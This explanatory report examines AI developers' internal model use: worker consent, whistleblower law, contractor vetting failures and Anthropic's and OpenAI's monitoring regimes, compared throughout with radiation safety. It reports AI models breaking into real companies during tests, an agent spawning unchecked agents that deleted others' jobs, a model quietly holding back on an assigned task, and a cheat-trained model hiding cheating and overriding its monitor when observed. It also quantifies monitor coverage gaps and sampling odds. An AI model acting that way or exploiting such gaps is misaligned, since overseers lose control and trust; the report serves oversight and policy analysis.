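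Resigning does not remove the most serious risk either. Employees can refuse to help create a catastrophic risk, but they will still be exposed to it. A radiation worker who leaves a plant stops receiving a dose there, whereas Coxon, if he is right about AI, is in as much danger now as he was at Anthropic.

An employee's consent does little to justify risks to people outside the company. Staff who own shares gain if a powerful model makes their company more valuable, while the people whose computers the model's agents might attack may gain nothing. Employees can have reason to accept risks to themselves in return for pay, but being paid also encourages them to underestimate the risks to everyone else.

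### Contractors and data labellers

Data labellers write or rate the answers that developers use to train models. Violent material can distress them, so their consent matters. That consent would be valid if they knew what the material was like before starting and could skip a task without losing their jobs.

Both conditions are harder to meet when the labeller works for an outside firm. The developer knows what its model tends to produce, but the labeller may hear only what the outside firm passes on. A labeller paid per task loses income by skipping one, and the developer can end the arrangement without dismissing any of its own staff.

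Some contractors have skilled and well-paid jobs. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that developers often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. These contractors may understand the danger as well as any employee, but California gives them less protection if they report it.

### Resignations and doubts inside the companies

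In November 2026, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit first.

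Both companies replied that they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Coxon's resignation was one of several in 2026. In February, one researcher left each company, days apart, and the one at OpenAI cited ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). By August, OpenAI had also lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other people who had led safety work, though Axios did not report why they left. LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson, another safety leader at OpenAI, resigned around the start of October over the risks of rapid progress. He called for safeguards as strong as those for nuclear technology.

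None of this shows what most employees think. Worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist, and two dozen sources are a small part of the two companies' staff. In February, Axios wrote that most people at these companies still expected to manage the technology without serious harm to society.

The accounts show that some well-informed employees don't accept the risks their companies are taking, so it would be wrong to assume that everyone who stays has consented. Resignations can also make a workforce look more willing than it was, because the people with the strongest objections have left.

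Some employees can disagree in public, since Hubinger and Marks did so under their own names while still working at Anthropic. Others may face retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that retaliation is almost impossible to prove in such a case, and that this discourages everyone else from speaking up.

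Employees have also acted together. In July, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed. The statement did not ask any company to slow down immediately. The main difficulty for its supporters is that a company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful rivals, so even a chief executive who shares the staff's fears may not slow down.

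### Knowing about hazards and refusing dangerous work

US employers must label hazardous chemicals, give workers safety data sheets and train them to handle the chemicals. Radiation workers can also ask for their dose records. AI staff have no close equivalent. In California they can read their employer's published safety framework, but SB 53 does not entitle them to see the confidential summaries of risks from internal use.

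The right to refuse dangerous work is narrow even in ordinary workplaces. An OSHA rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), protects workers who refuse a task in good faith because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. The danger must be too urgent to wait for an inspection, and workers must, where possible, first ask the employer to fix it.

The rule covers AI staff too, but it was designed for dangers to the worker, such as a room full of toxic gas. It would probably not protect a researcher who refused to start 10,000 hacking agents because their isolation looked weak, since the people in danger would be somewhere else. For AI staff, a right to refuse would have to cover serious danger to outsiders.

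### Whistleblower protection in California

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) protects some staff who report dangers outside the company. It gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law protects other employees only when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, including SB 53.

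| Who reports | A violation of SB 53 | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employees | Protected | Protected |
| Other employees | Protected | Not protected |
| Contractors | Not protected | Not protected |
| Staff of outside evaluators | Not protected | Not protected |

Nobody yet knows how many people the first row includes. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it could cover anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide. Contractors might also persuade a court to treat them as employees if they work full time for one developer on a long contract.

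An earlier version of the bill included contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists their removal among several changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns.

Reports of a catastrophic danger also have to meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Suppose an employee had warned the attorney general in June 2026 that OpenAI's test agents might escape and break into another company. The damage at Hugging Face was far below $1 billion, so the employee would probably have needed to show a reasonable belief that OpenAI was violating a law or its own framework. New York's general whistleblower law can protect someone who reports a serious danger even if it threatens only one person.

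SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel. The company must update the person who made the report every month. Every quarter, it must share reports with its directors and officers, except anyone accused in the report. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them even without the report.

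The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, and Kokotajlo put shares worth 200 times that amount at risk. A successful lawsuit could cost a company much more. But even a protected report may achieve little, because the attorney general has no clear power to intervene when a dangerous activity is legal.

### Federal proposals

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties in May 2025, would lower the threshold for protection. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and entitle those who suffer retaliation to their jobs back and double the pay they lost.

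Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want several changes. As written, the bill protects reports of a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it. A company could point to almost any response as a defence, and the whistleblower would have to show that the response was inadequate. It also leaves out employees of independent organisations that test a developer's models, who may be the first to notice that the developer has misreported the results.

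Gitau and colleagues also propose protecting people who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state AI law. This would be closer to a right to refuse dangerous work, but the researcher with the badly isolated agents would still need to identify a law the test would break.

The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has a whistleblower section. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes another bill, which three House members introduced on October 9 to protect people who report wrongdoing at workplaces under the Federal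 Trade Commission's jurisdiction. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

### Could the public consent?

No company could ask permission from everyone its agents might harm. Society accepts many other risks without individual consent. A nuclear plant's neighbours do not sign consent forms, and pedestrians do not approve each new driver. If every person at risk had a veto, nobody could build a power station or open a road. Defenders of such risks argue that imposing them can be fair if elected governments set public rules and the people at risk share the benefits.

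Radiation rules come fairly close to this. Anyone can look up the 1 mSv limit, the NRC invited comments before changing its rules, and people who live near a nuclear plant can use its electricity.

The rules for internal AI use also have some democratic support. California's Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none. But lawmakers later removed the requirement that companies publish risk assessments for internal models, so voters cannot find out how much risk companies impose under the rules. People outside California had no vote, including Australians, whose government was among the victims of the incidents disclosed in September.

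Opinion polls can tell lawmakers what people want, but they are a weak form of consent. People can tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast without rejecting a particular test, or like chatbots without agreeing to let an escaped agent read their data. Their answers also depend on what they know, and few people can judge a model that its developer has kept secret. Even a large majority in favour would not show that the minority had accepted the risk. For the same reason, the public radiation limit protects everyone who lives near a nuclear plant, including those who oppose it.

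Surveys of experts have a different limit. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%. The researchers were predicting this risk, not saying that they or anyone else would accept it.

The public does share some benefits of unreleased models, such as research results that staff produce with them and publish. But the company decides which benefits to share and when, and a model that mainly helps its own staff write code may give outsiders little in return for the risk.

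More openness would make public consent more meaningful. METR argues that people should know what a developer is doing to reduce the risks it imposes on them, and that independent experts should check those measures. It accepts that some technical details should stay secret for security. Disclosure can also help people protect themselves. For example, if people knew that a company had an unreleased model that could make convincing fake photographs of any scene, they could be more sceptical of photographs before anyone misused the model.

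## Are internal users screened, trained and monitored well enough?

A company that removes a model's filters for internal users has to screen and train those users instead, and monitor what they and their agents do. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that screening had failed for a group of about 50,000 contractors and that its monitoring had large gaps. OpenAI described a faster monitoring system the same month. Neither company can yet measure the danger from internal use the way a dosimeter measures a worker's exposure to radiation.

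### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

Outside vendors supply Anthropic with contractors who talk to its models and rate the answers on what the company calls human feedback platforms. In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the classifiers did not run on any traffic through those platforms from then until April 2026. The contractors generated around 133 million exchanges in that time.

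The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so no suspicious request reached a reviewer. Anthropic still had transcripts of the conversations, but somebody would have had to search them.

Nobody noticed the fault because the record was missing. Some contractors were red-teamers, whose job was to try to get dangerous answers out of the models. Working classifiers would have flagged many of their requests, so zero flags in eleven months should have looked wrong. Sending a single test request that the classifiers were supposed to block would also have exposed the problem at any point in that period.

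Anthropic's October 2024 plan proposed careful vetting as a substitute for filters when a trusted partner needed adjusted safeguards. Its feedback platforms had neither filters nor careful vetting. Anthropic left the vetting to its vendors, and now says many of them "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the less demanding of its two weapons threats and covers individuals or small groups with limited resources who try to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

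Poor screening is more serious in a larger group. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would misuse a model to make a weapon, and that good vetting reduces this to one in a million. A group of 5,000 well-vetted employees then has about a 0.5% chance of including such a person. Without effective screening, a group of 50,000 has about a 40% chance. The rates are invented, but the comparison shows why a company cannot assume that its internal users are few and trusted.

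### What Anthropic found when it looked back

Anthropic had a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that people sent on the platforms during the gap. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and another 378 came from red-teaming, which left 62.

Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered material with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It believes someone trying to make a weapon would need repeated help over several weeks.

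The search covered every message, so this is better evidence than a spot check. But a malicious contractor could have hidden most easily among the red-teamers, whose job included asking dangerous questions, and staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts (8%). If five of the 378 had come from someone with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time.

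The argument about short conversations is also incomplete, because one person can return to a subject across many of them. The contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so many of them used the models often enough to do this over several weeks. Whether anyone did so matters more than the length of a typical conversation.

According to The Next Web, the discovery made Anthropic think similar faults elsewhere were more likely. It had already found at least one. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of filters that should have kept certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data. The filters were misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing.

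### The revised risk rating

Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* in February 2026, while the contractor gap was still open. The report put the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons at "very low but not negligible" and listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the protections behind that rating. At the time, about 50,000 people were in effect exempt, and Anthropic had not vetted them.

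The company has since acknowledged that in February it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It now says the risk at that time was "low" instead of "very low". Separately, it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August.

Few companies publicly correct their own safety ratings, and according to The Next Web, none of Anthropic's rivals has published anything comparable about its safeguards. But as thezvi points out, no strict definition seems to separate "very low" from "low" or "medium", so a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk was twice as high as it first said or fifty times as high.

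### Insiders and hijacked agents

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip about another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which they could use without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and says that nobody took model weights or customer data. The contractors had passed their vendors' checks, and Anthropic's own systems had not flagged the access.

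Vetting is weakest against a skilled insider who intends to deceive the employer. Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but in May 2025 the company narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. That exclusion still applies, according to the rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic says no leading AI developer currently meets the higher standard.

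Companies can reduce their dependence on any one person's honesty. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to model weights and makes holders of privileged cloud accounts verify their identity every hour. It has also cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to the weights. These measures protect against theft of the weights, but they do less to stop an employee from misusing a model through the ordinary interface, which doesn't require access to the weights.

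Agents are internal users too, and a background check cannot cover them. If an honest employee's agent reads a web page where an attacker has planted instructions (prompt injection), it may start working for the attacker. An agent without filters on biological content would be especially useful to a weapon maker, but Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help from a hijacked agent. As rud.is explains the argument, criminals already have a strong financial reason to hijack agents on a large scale, because they would get free computing for ordinary work. Since no major scheme like this has come to light, the practical obstacles are probably severe.

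That argument is reasonable for an attack that needs weeks of reliable access. It applies less to an attacker who needs an agent to take one harmful action, such as copying a file, because succeeding once would not require a large or lasting scheme.

### What staff have to learn

Employers must teach radiation workers about the hazard and how to respond to alarms if the workers are likely to receive more than 1 mSv a year. The leading AI companies' recent safety announcements describe little comparable training. OpenAI described its new detectors and isolation rules at length in August 2026 but named no course or test that staff must pass before they use an unrestricted model or supervise agents. Anthropic named none either when it explained its own changes that month. Staff may well receive such training, but outsiders cannot judge it from these announcements.

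Anthropic's non-binding 2024 plan included a promise to "educate employees on insider risk" and to encourage them to report it. This kind of training prepares staff for a colleague who might steal or leak something, but an engineer could complete it without learning how to set an agent's permissions. In early 2026, Anthropic also expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

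The closest thing to published instructions for supervising dangerous agents is a set of practices that Anthropic wrote for outside organisations. It asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to them, and says that it follows them internally. They include these steps:

- Run the test in an isolated environment, normally without internet access, and verify the isolation before every evaluation.
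- Confirm that the task is possible, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't.
- Phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").
- Run a live monitor that knows the limits of the exercise, alerts a person if the model exceeds them, and ends the run.

Each step addresses a specific mistake. In Anthropic's July incidents, for example, the models were falsely told they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat real companies' systems as part of the simulation. But the practices cover hacking tests, while most internal agents do ordinary work such as writing code. Anthropic was still preparing a version of the practices for partners who use Mythos 5 for other purposes.

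Some failures at Anthropic suggest that supervisors also need to learn how to assess warnings and review an agent's work. When automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so models kept training on those tasks for longer than they should have. In another case, staff running an experiment asked Claude to invent new kinds of data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but held back from inventing new ones. Staff found out only three days later, when someone reviewed its notebook; checking only whether the agent was still running would not have revealed the problem.

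Training cannot prevent every mistake, so automatic controls are often more reliable. Anthropic, for example, is building controls that stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its rules require.

### OpenAI's staged monitoring

OpenAI's system, which it described on August 18, 2026, uses quick checks on everything and slower ones on whatever looks suspicious:

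1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. If they find a possible problem, increasingly powerful automated investigators examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces the activity.
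4. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last rule is the strictest because it makes stopping the default. Staff who are still unsure after half an hour are supposed to pause a training run that may be very expensive. If the run could instead continue until somebody proved there was a problem, a confusing case could go on for days.

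The first 30 minutes begin only when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, so no deadline applies to anything the detectors miss. If an alert takes the full 30 minutes and the teams then take another 30, an agent could continue for an hour. That would have been too slow to contain the malicious software that Mythos 5 published, which 15 systems installed within about an hour.

OpenAI therefore also limits what agents can reach. Its new network controls should prevent a single break-in from giving an agent access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI had announced restrictions on network and tool access for its more capable models earlier in August, when it first said that Astra might have critical hacking ability.

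OpenAI now requires the new monitoring whenever reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts) or an evaluation involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires the monitoring for every use with tools. Previously, OpenAI had concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and not on tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

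OpenAI estimates that monitoring costs roughly 20% as much as the computing being monitored, though this varies widely between tasks. At that rate, a company that spends $100 million running agents would spend about $20 million more to monitor them. The expense gives companies a reason to check only a sample, and a developer racing its rivals may be tempted to do so. OpenAI did not disclose in its announcement how many dangerous actions the detectors miss, so outsiders can compare its coverage with other companies' but not its accuracy.

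### Anthropic's offline monitoring

Anthropic argues in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that misalignment is more likely to cause catastrophic harm through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use. It monitors internal use mainly through offline monitoring, in which other Claude models check records afterwards for deception, sabotage, attempts to weaken security or avoid monitoring, and severe departures from what the user wanted.

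The table shows how much of the traffic from most internal users Anthropic checked as of July 2026. The last column gives the number of times a model would have to do something for the monitor to have at least an even chance of checking one instance.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor checks | Share checked | Repeats for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning in the most common agent software | Output only | All | 1 |
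| Other written reasoning with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 14 |
| Tool calls with a possible impact, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 3 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 347 |
| Any traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently | 3,466 |

The output-only monitor sends everything it flags to a second monitor, which checks both prompts and outputs. According to rud.is, about half the text from agent software reaches this second monitor at some point.

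The last column matters because Anthropic's safety case depends on monitors having many chances to catch a harmful model. As thezvi summarises it, a model that wanted to cause lasting harm would have to think about it so often that the monitors would catch it at least once. This is plausible for the most common coding agents. But where Anthropic samples 0.2% of traffic, a model could misbehave a hundred times and still have about an 82% chance that the monitor checked none of those attempts. The argument also doesn't work for harm that requires only one successful action.

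Checks on agents' actions raise far more alarms than people can read, so a second stage filters them, and some flagged actions never reach a person. In Anthropic's tests, this filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi notes that in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Researchers then read around 50 records of agent activity a week.

Anthropic admits that its monitoring has other weaknesses. Its coverage has gaps that a sufficiently aware model could predict, and there are simple ways to disable it, described only in an unpublished version of the report. When staff asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses, none mentioned these. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model that planned to exploit a weakness would also have reason not to mention it.

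A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 looking for flaws in the system and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic wrote that none was as severe as those it already knew about. Thezvi observes that this is less comforting than it sounds, because it means the system already had worse flaws.

After the July incidents, Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents, so the shares in the table probably understate its current coverage. It also introduced a real-time classifier for hacking tests. If a model aggressively probes the limits of its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For the risks it covers, this is stronger than OpenAI's alert within 30 minutes, because it prevents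 the harmful action.

### The agents that deleted other people's jobs

One episode in the August report shows how several small gaps can combine. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not monitoring this employee's use of AI. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and nobody was monitoring those either. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs that were running or waiting on the machines.

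Anthropic noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it cannot confirm this without a monitoring record. If the agent had copied data instead, there might have been no visible damage to alert anyone.

The employee had presumably passed the company's checks and seems to have meant no harm, so better screening would not have helped. Training might have helped if it had taught staff to check what permissions an agent passes on. Anthropic says that newer blocking controls would very likely have prevented the agents from running without permission checks. When Anthropic published the report, its offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or every use of its most sensitive computers.

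### Incidents that stayed in the records for months

Anthropic logs what a model does in each test run (Fortune, 2026), so it had records of its models breaking into real companies well before it knew about the break-ins. It began reviewing 141,006 runs on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and published its findings a week later.

The earliest of the three incidents Anthropic uncovered happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The Office of Rep. Casar, in the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter to the company that nothing in its answers suggested that its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents". The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a fourth incident happened in January and that Anthropic did not discover it until August.

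Anthropic says it missed them because it had concentrated on monitoring the agents its staff used for everyday work and gave less attention to tests, especially those run with outside partners. It watched some high-risk tests live but generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

Sampling often misses rare events. Only six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in. A random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of them, and a 1% sample a 6% chance. The monitor would still have had to recognise the break-in. Once Anthropic decided to check everything, it took only a week, so the delay came from its choice of what to review, not a technical obstacle.

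Live monitoring might also have helped, because some models showed signs of trouble during the tests and a person watching could have asked why. Anthropic later wrote that in some cases the models tried to stop the task.

### Who checks the monitors

Outsiders such as METR have examined parts of these systems, but the companies decide how much those outsiders see. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has formal powers over the company's safety governance, can request an external review of the risk reports, but it had not requested one for the August edition.

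Anthropic gave one of its own models, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew about misalignment. The review took 24 minutes. The model described the section as candid on the whole but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed from the public version one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave.

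Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them, which is more than most companies do with an internal review. But Mythos 5 was one of the models being assessed, as it pointed out, so its approval can't replace an independent check.

### How a dosimeter differs

A radiation worker's dosimeter measures a quantity that decades of health studies have linked to cancer. The readings share a unit, so a hospital and a nuclear plant can compare them. They can also be added, so a worker who receives 10 mSv this year and 10 mSv next year has received 20 mSv. Under the linear no-threshold model, the two years carry equal risk. If employers keep the records, they can calculate a worker's total dose over a whole career.

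AI monitoring mostly looks for events, such as an attempt to reach a forbidden computer, and there is no agreed way to combine these events into a measure of risk. Suppose a company reports 40 serious flags in one quarter and 80 in the next. Its models may have become more dangerous, or it may have doubled the share of traffic it checks. Ten attempts to read a restricted file might also matter less than one attempt to copy model weights, but there is no accepted standard for weighting them.

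Risk from AI use can also accumulate over many requests. Anthropic expects that help with a biological weapon would become dangerous only over weeks, and it says it has caught several attacks by outsiders only by comparing many requests over time. A monitor that judged each request separately could approve every request in such a series. The nearest equivalent to a career dose would be a record of everything one person or agent has asked for on a sensitive subject. Someone would still have to interpret the pattern in that record, which would not provide a number tied to a known probability of harm.

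A dosimeter also shows the danger to the person who wears it, while the monitoring of internal AI use mainly concerns danger to other people. That makes the monitoring more like the instruments that measure what leaves a nuclear plant's chimney. But those instruments, like dosimeters, measure a quantity, which the plant can use to calculate its neighbours' doses.

Finally, unlike radiation, a model may recognise that it is being observed and behave differently. Anthropic tested this with an early version of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat for higher scores. On impossible coding tasks, the model cheated significantly less when the instructions described the exercise as a test for cheating, and it often explained that it was expected not to cheat. When staff said they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide its cheating or override its monitor. In simulations, Anthropic's public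 models misbehaved less than a model it had trained to cheat. The experiments therefore show what is possible, but not that the models staff use every day evade their monitors.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as it did when Anthropic tried one of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 attack. Training could make this problem worse by teaching a model to write reasoning that looks harmless, so companies try to keep the reasoning out of the scores they use in training. Anthropic found that it had accidentally let the reasoning influence the scores in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. According to thezvi, the company believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful to monitors.

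OpenAI's first detectors depend less on a model's own account because they inspect its internal activity. Anthropic adjusted the classifier it uses during training so that models would have no incentive to learn to evade it. Dosimeter designers don't have to account for unreliable self-reports or learned evasion.

### The case that AI is easier to monitor

Defenders of internal use can answer that, unlike with radiation exposure, a company can record everything a model does and stop it at once. A standard radiation badge gives only the total dose for the weeks or months in which someone wore it, and doesn't show which task caused the dose or whether it could have been lower. A dose also can't be undone, and a worker who has inhaled a long-lived radioactive metal, such as the actinium at the Mound site, continues to receive radiation after leaving the room.

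Complete records are an advantage because a company can search them again whenever it has a better monitor or learns of a new danger. Anthropic, for example, searched eleven months of contractors' messages with a model that did not exist when many of the contractors wrote them. A company can also rerun a model from a chosen point in a record to see whether the model would do the same thing again, which a radiation-safety officer cannot do with an accident.

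The advantage exists only if the company keeps the records and checks them. Anthropic's unmonitored agents left nothing that could show what they had intended. When a worker's radiation badge is missing, a plant can often estimate the lost dose from the radiation level in the room and coworkers' readings, but there is no comparable way to estimate what an unrecorded agent did. Dosimetry has also failed badly, as at the Fernald site. In both fields, the monitoring has to be in use and someone has to test it regularly.

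The ability to stop a model is also valuable, as AISI showed when its staff halted every test within an hour of an alert. But stopping an agent does not recover stolen data, remove malicious software from a stranger's computer, or disable a copy of the weights that a thief has taken. A company also has to know about a problem before it can stop it. Anthropic could have ended its January test of Opus 4.6 at any moment, but it did not learn of the intrusion until August.

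## How could separate requirements for staff and the public be set?

Regulators and companies could set the same requirements for internal and public use, set lighter or stricter ones for internal use, or set different measures for each that protect outsiders equally well. The last approach is closest to how the radiation rules protect a plant's neighbours. It is also the hardest to check, because there is no agreed way to measure AI risk.

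### The same requirements everywhere

Kwon and Casper argue that the safety and security requirements for released models should also apply when developers use comparable models internally. Developers already know how to meet those requirements, and they could no longer avoid them by not releasing a model. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, also wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses.

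Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* goes further, proposing to limit companies to publicly released models in their own research and development. Outsiders could then see how capable those models are.

Taken literally, a requirement for identical safeguards would stop the tests and safety research that need unrestricted models. Brinton's rule would also give a company a reason to release a powerful model too early if it wanted the model for its own research. And the public safeguards might not be enough, since a filter designed for customers' questions does little to control an agent that can edit training code.

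### Lighter requirements inside

If the main danger is misuse by strangers, it seems excessive to subject a few thousand vetted employees to every safeguard designed for a hundred million customers. Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to this position, though only for misuse.

Mills found that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to keep the most powerful models in-house. That would make sense if a model could be too dangerous for the public but safe enough for the company. The break-ins of 2026 count against this, because they did not involve malicious customers. Lighter rules for staff would also mean that the least restricted models were used inside the company, where outsiders have the least visibility.

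### Stricter requirements inside

Internal models often have more access than public ones, and they also help build their successors. A fault in a model that writes training code could therefore spread to later models, including public ones. Several proposals from 2026 would require companies to wait before using a new model in their own AI research.

Anthropic's chief executive, the most prominent supporter of such a wait, proposed 60 to 90 days in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Anthropic has committed to 14 days. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting with 10 days and possibly increasing to 90, with only safety testing allowed during the wait.

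*How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, describes a much longer delay. Companies could use a model for AI research only if its training had finished perhaps nine months earlier. Customers would then probably get new models before the developer's own researchers could use them, which would reverse the present order and give society more time to respond.

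Short waits may not gain much time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. During a wait, researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind. Amodei had earlier argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

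Regulators could instead cap the computing power a company spends on making models more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) tentatively judge such caps as good as delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows progress immediately, while the benefits of a delay come later.

All these rules would slow useful research as well as dangerous research. A country that adopted them alone might also fall behind its rivals, although the AI Futures Project replies that slower American companies would leave Chinese ones less to copy or steal. Waiting makes a model safer only if someone uses the time to test it and can refuse permission if the results are bad.

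### Different measures with equal protection for outsiders

Maheshwari and colleagues come closest to the fourth position. They ask developers to write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. For internal use, it should show that the model does not add meaningfully more risk than publicly available AI and other tools. A company could remove a filter so that research could continue, as long as something else kept the added risk to outsiders low.

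The safety case has to address whether misbehaving models and malicious insiders each have the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. Maheshwari and colleagues expect that, as models improve, the first arguments to fail will be those claiming that a model lacks the means. Arguments about opportunity depend on controls that the company regularly tests by trying to defeat them. In the long run, a model's motives may matter most, but they are hard to measure because models sometimes pretend to be aligned.

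If public AI is the baseline, a careless company could release a more dangerous model, and every other company could then use it to justify more risk from its own internal models. The 1 mSv radiation limit is fixed, so a leak at one plant doesn't allow other plants to expose the public to more radiation.

### Rules for internal use

In 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed that companies extend their safety policies to internal use and test each highly advanced model before staff start working with it. The company would test whether the model can scheme and whether it could still control the model if it did. It would use the results to decide what restrictions the model needed, and in the most extreme case would not use the model at all.

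A written policy would then set out who could use the model, for what purposes and under what conditions. It would cover AI agents as well as people. Security researchers might get full access, for example, while sales staff got little or none. Users might need training before getting access. Permissions would narrow as models became more capable. A company could also limit how much critical code a model wrote without review.

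Stix and colleagues propose that a team of employees test a model and report to an independent board, which would decide whether internal use could begin. The board could consist of outside experts or, once models raised national security concerns, government officials. Stix and colleagues concede that an outside board may fail if others can overrule or disband it.

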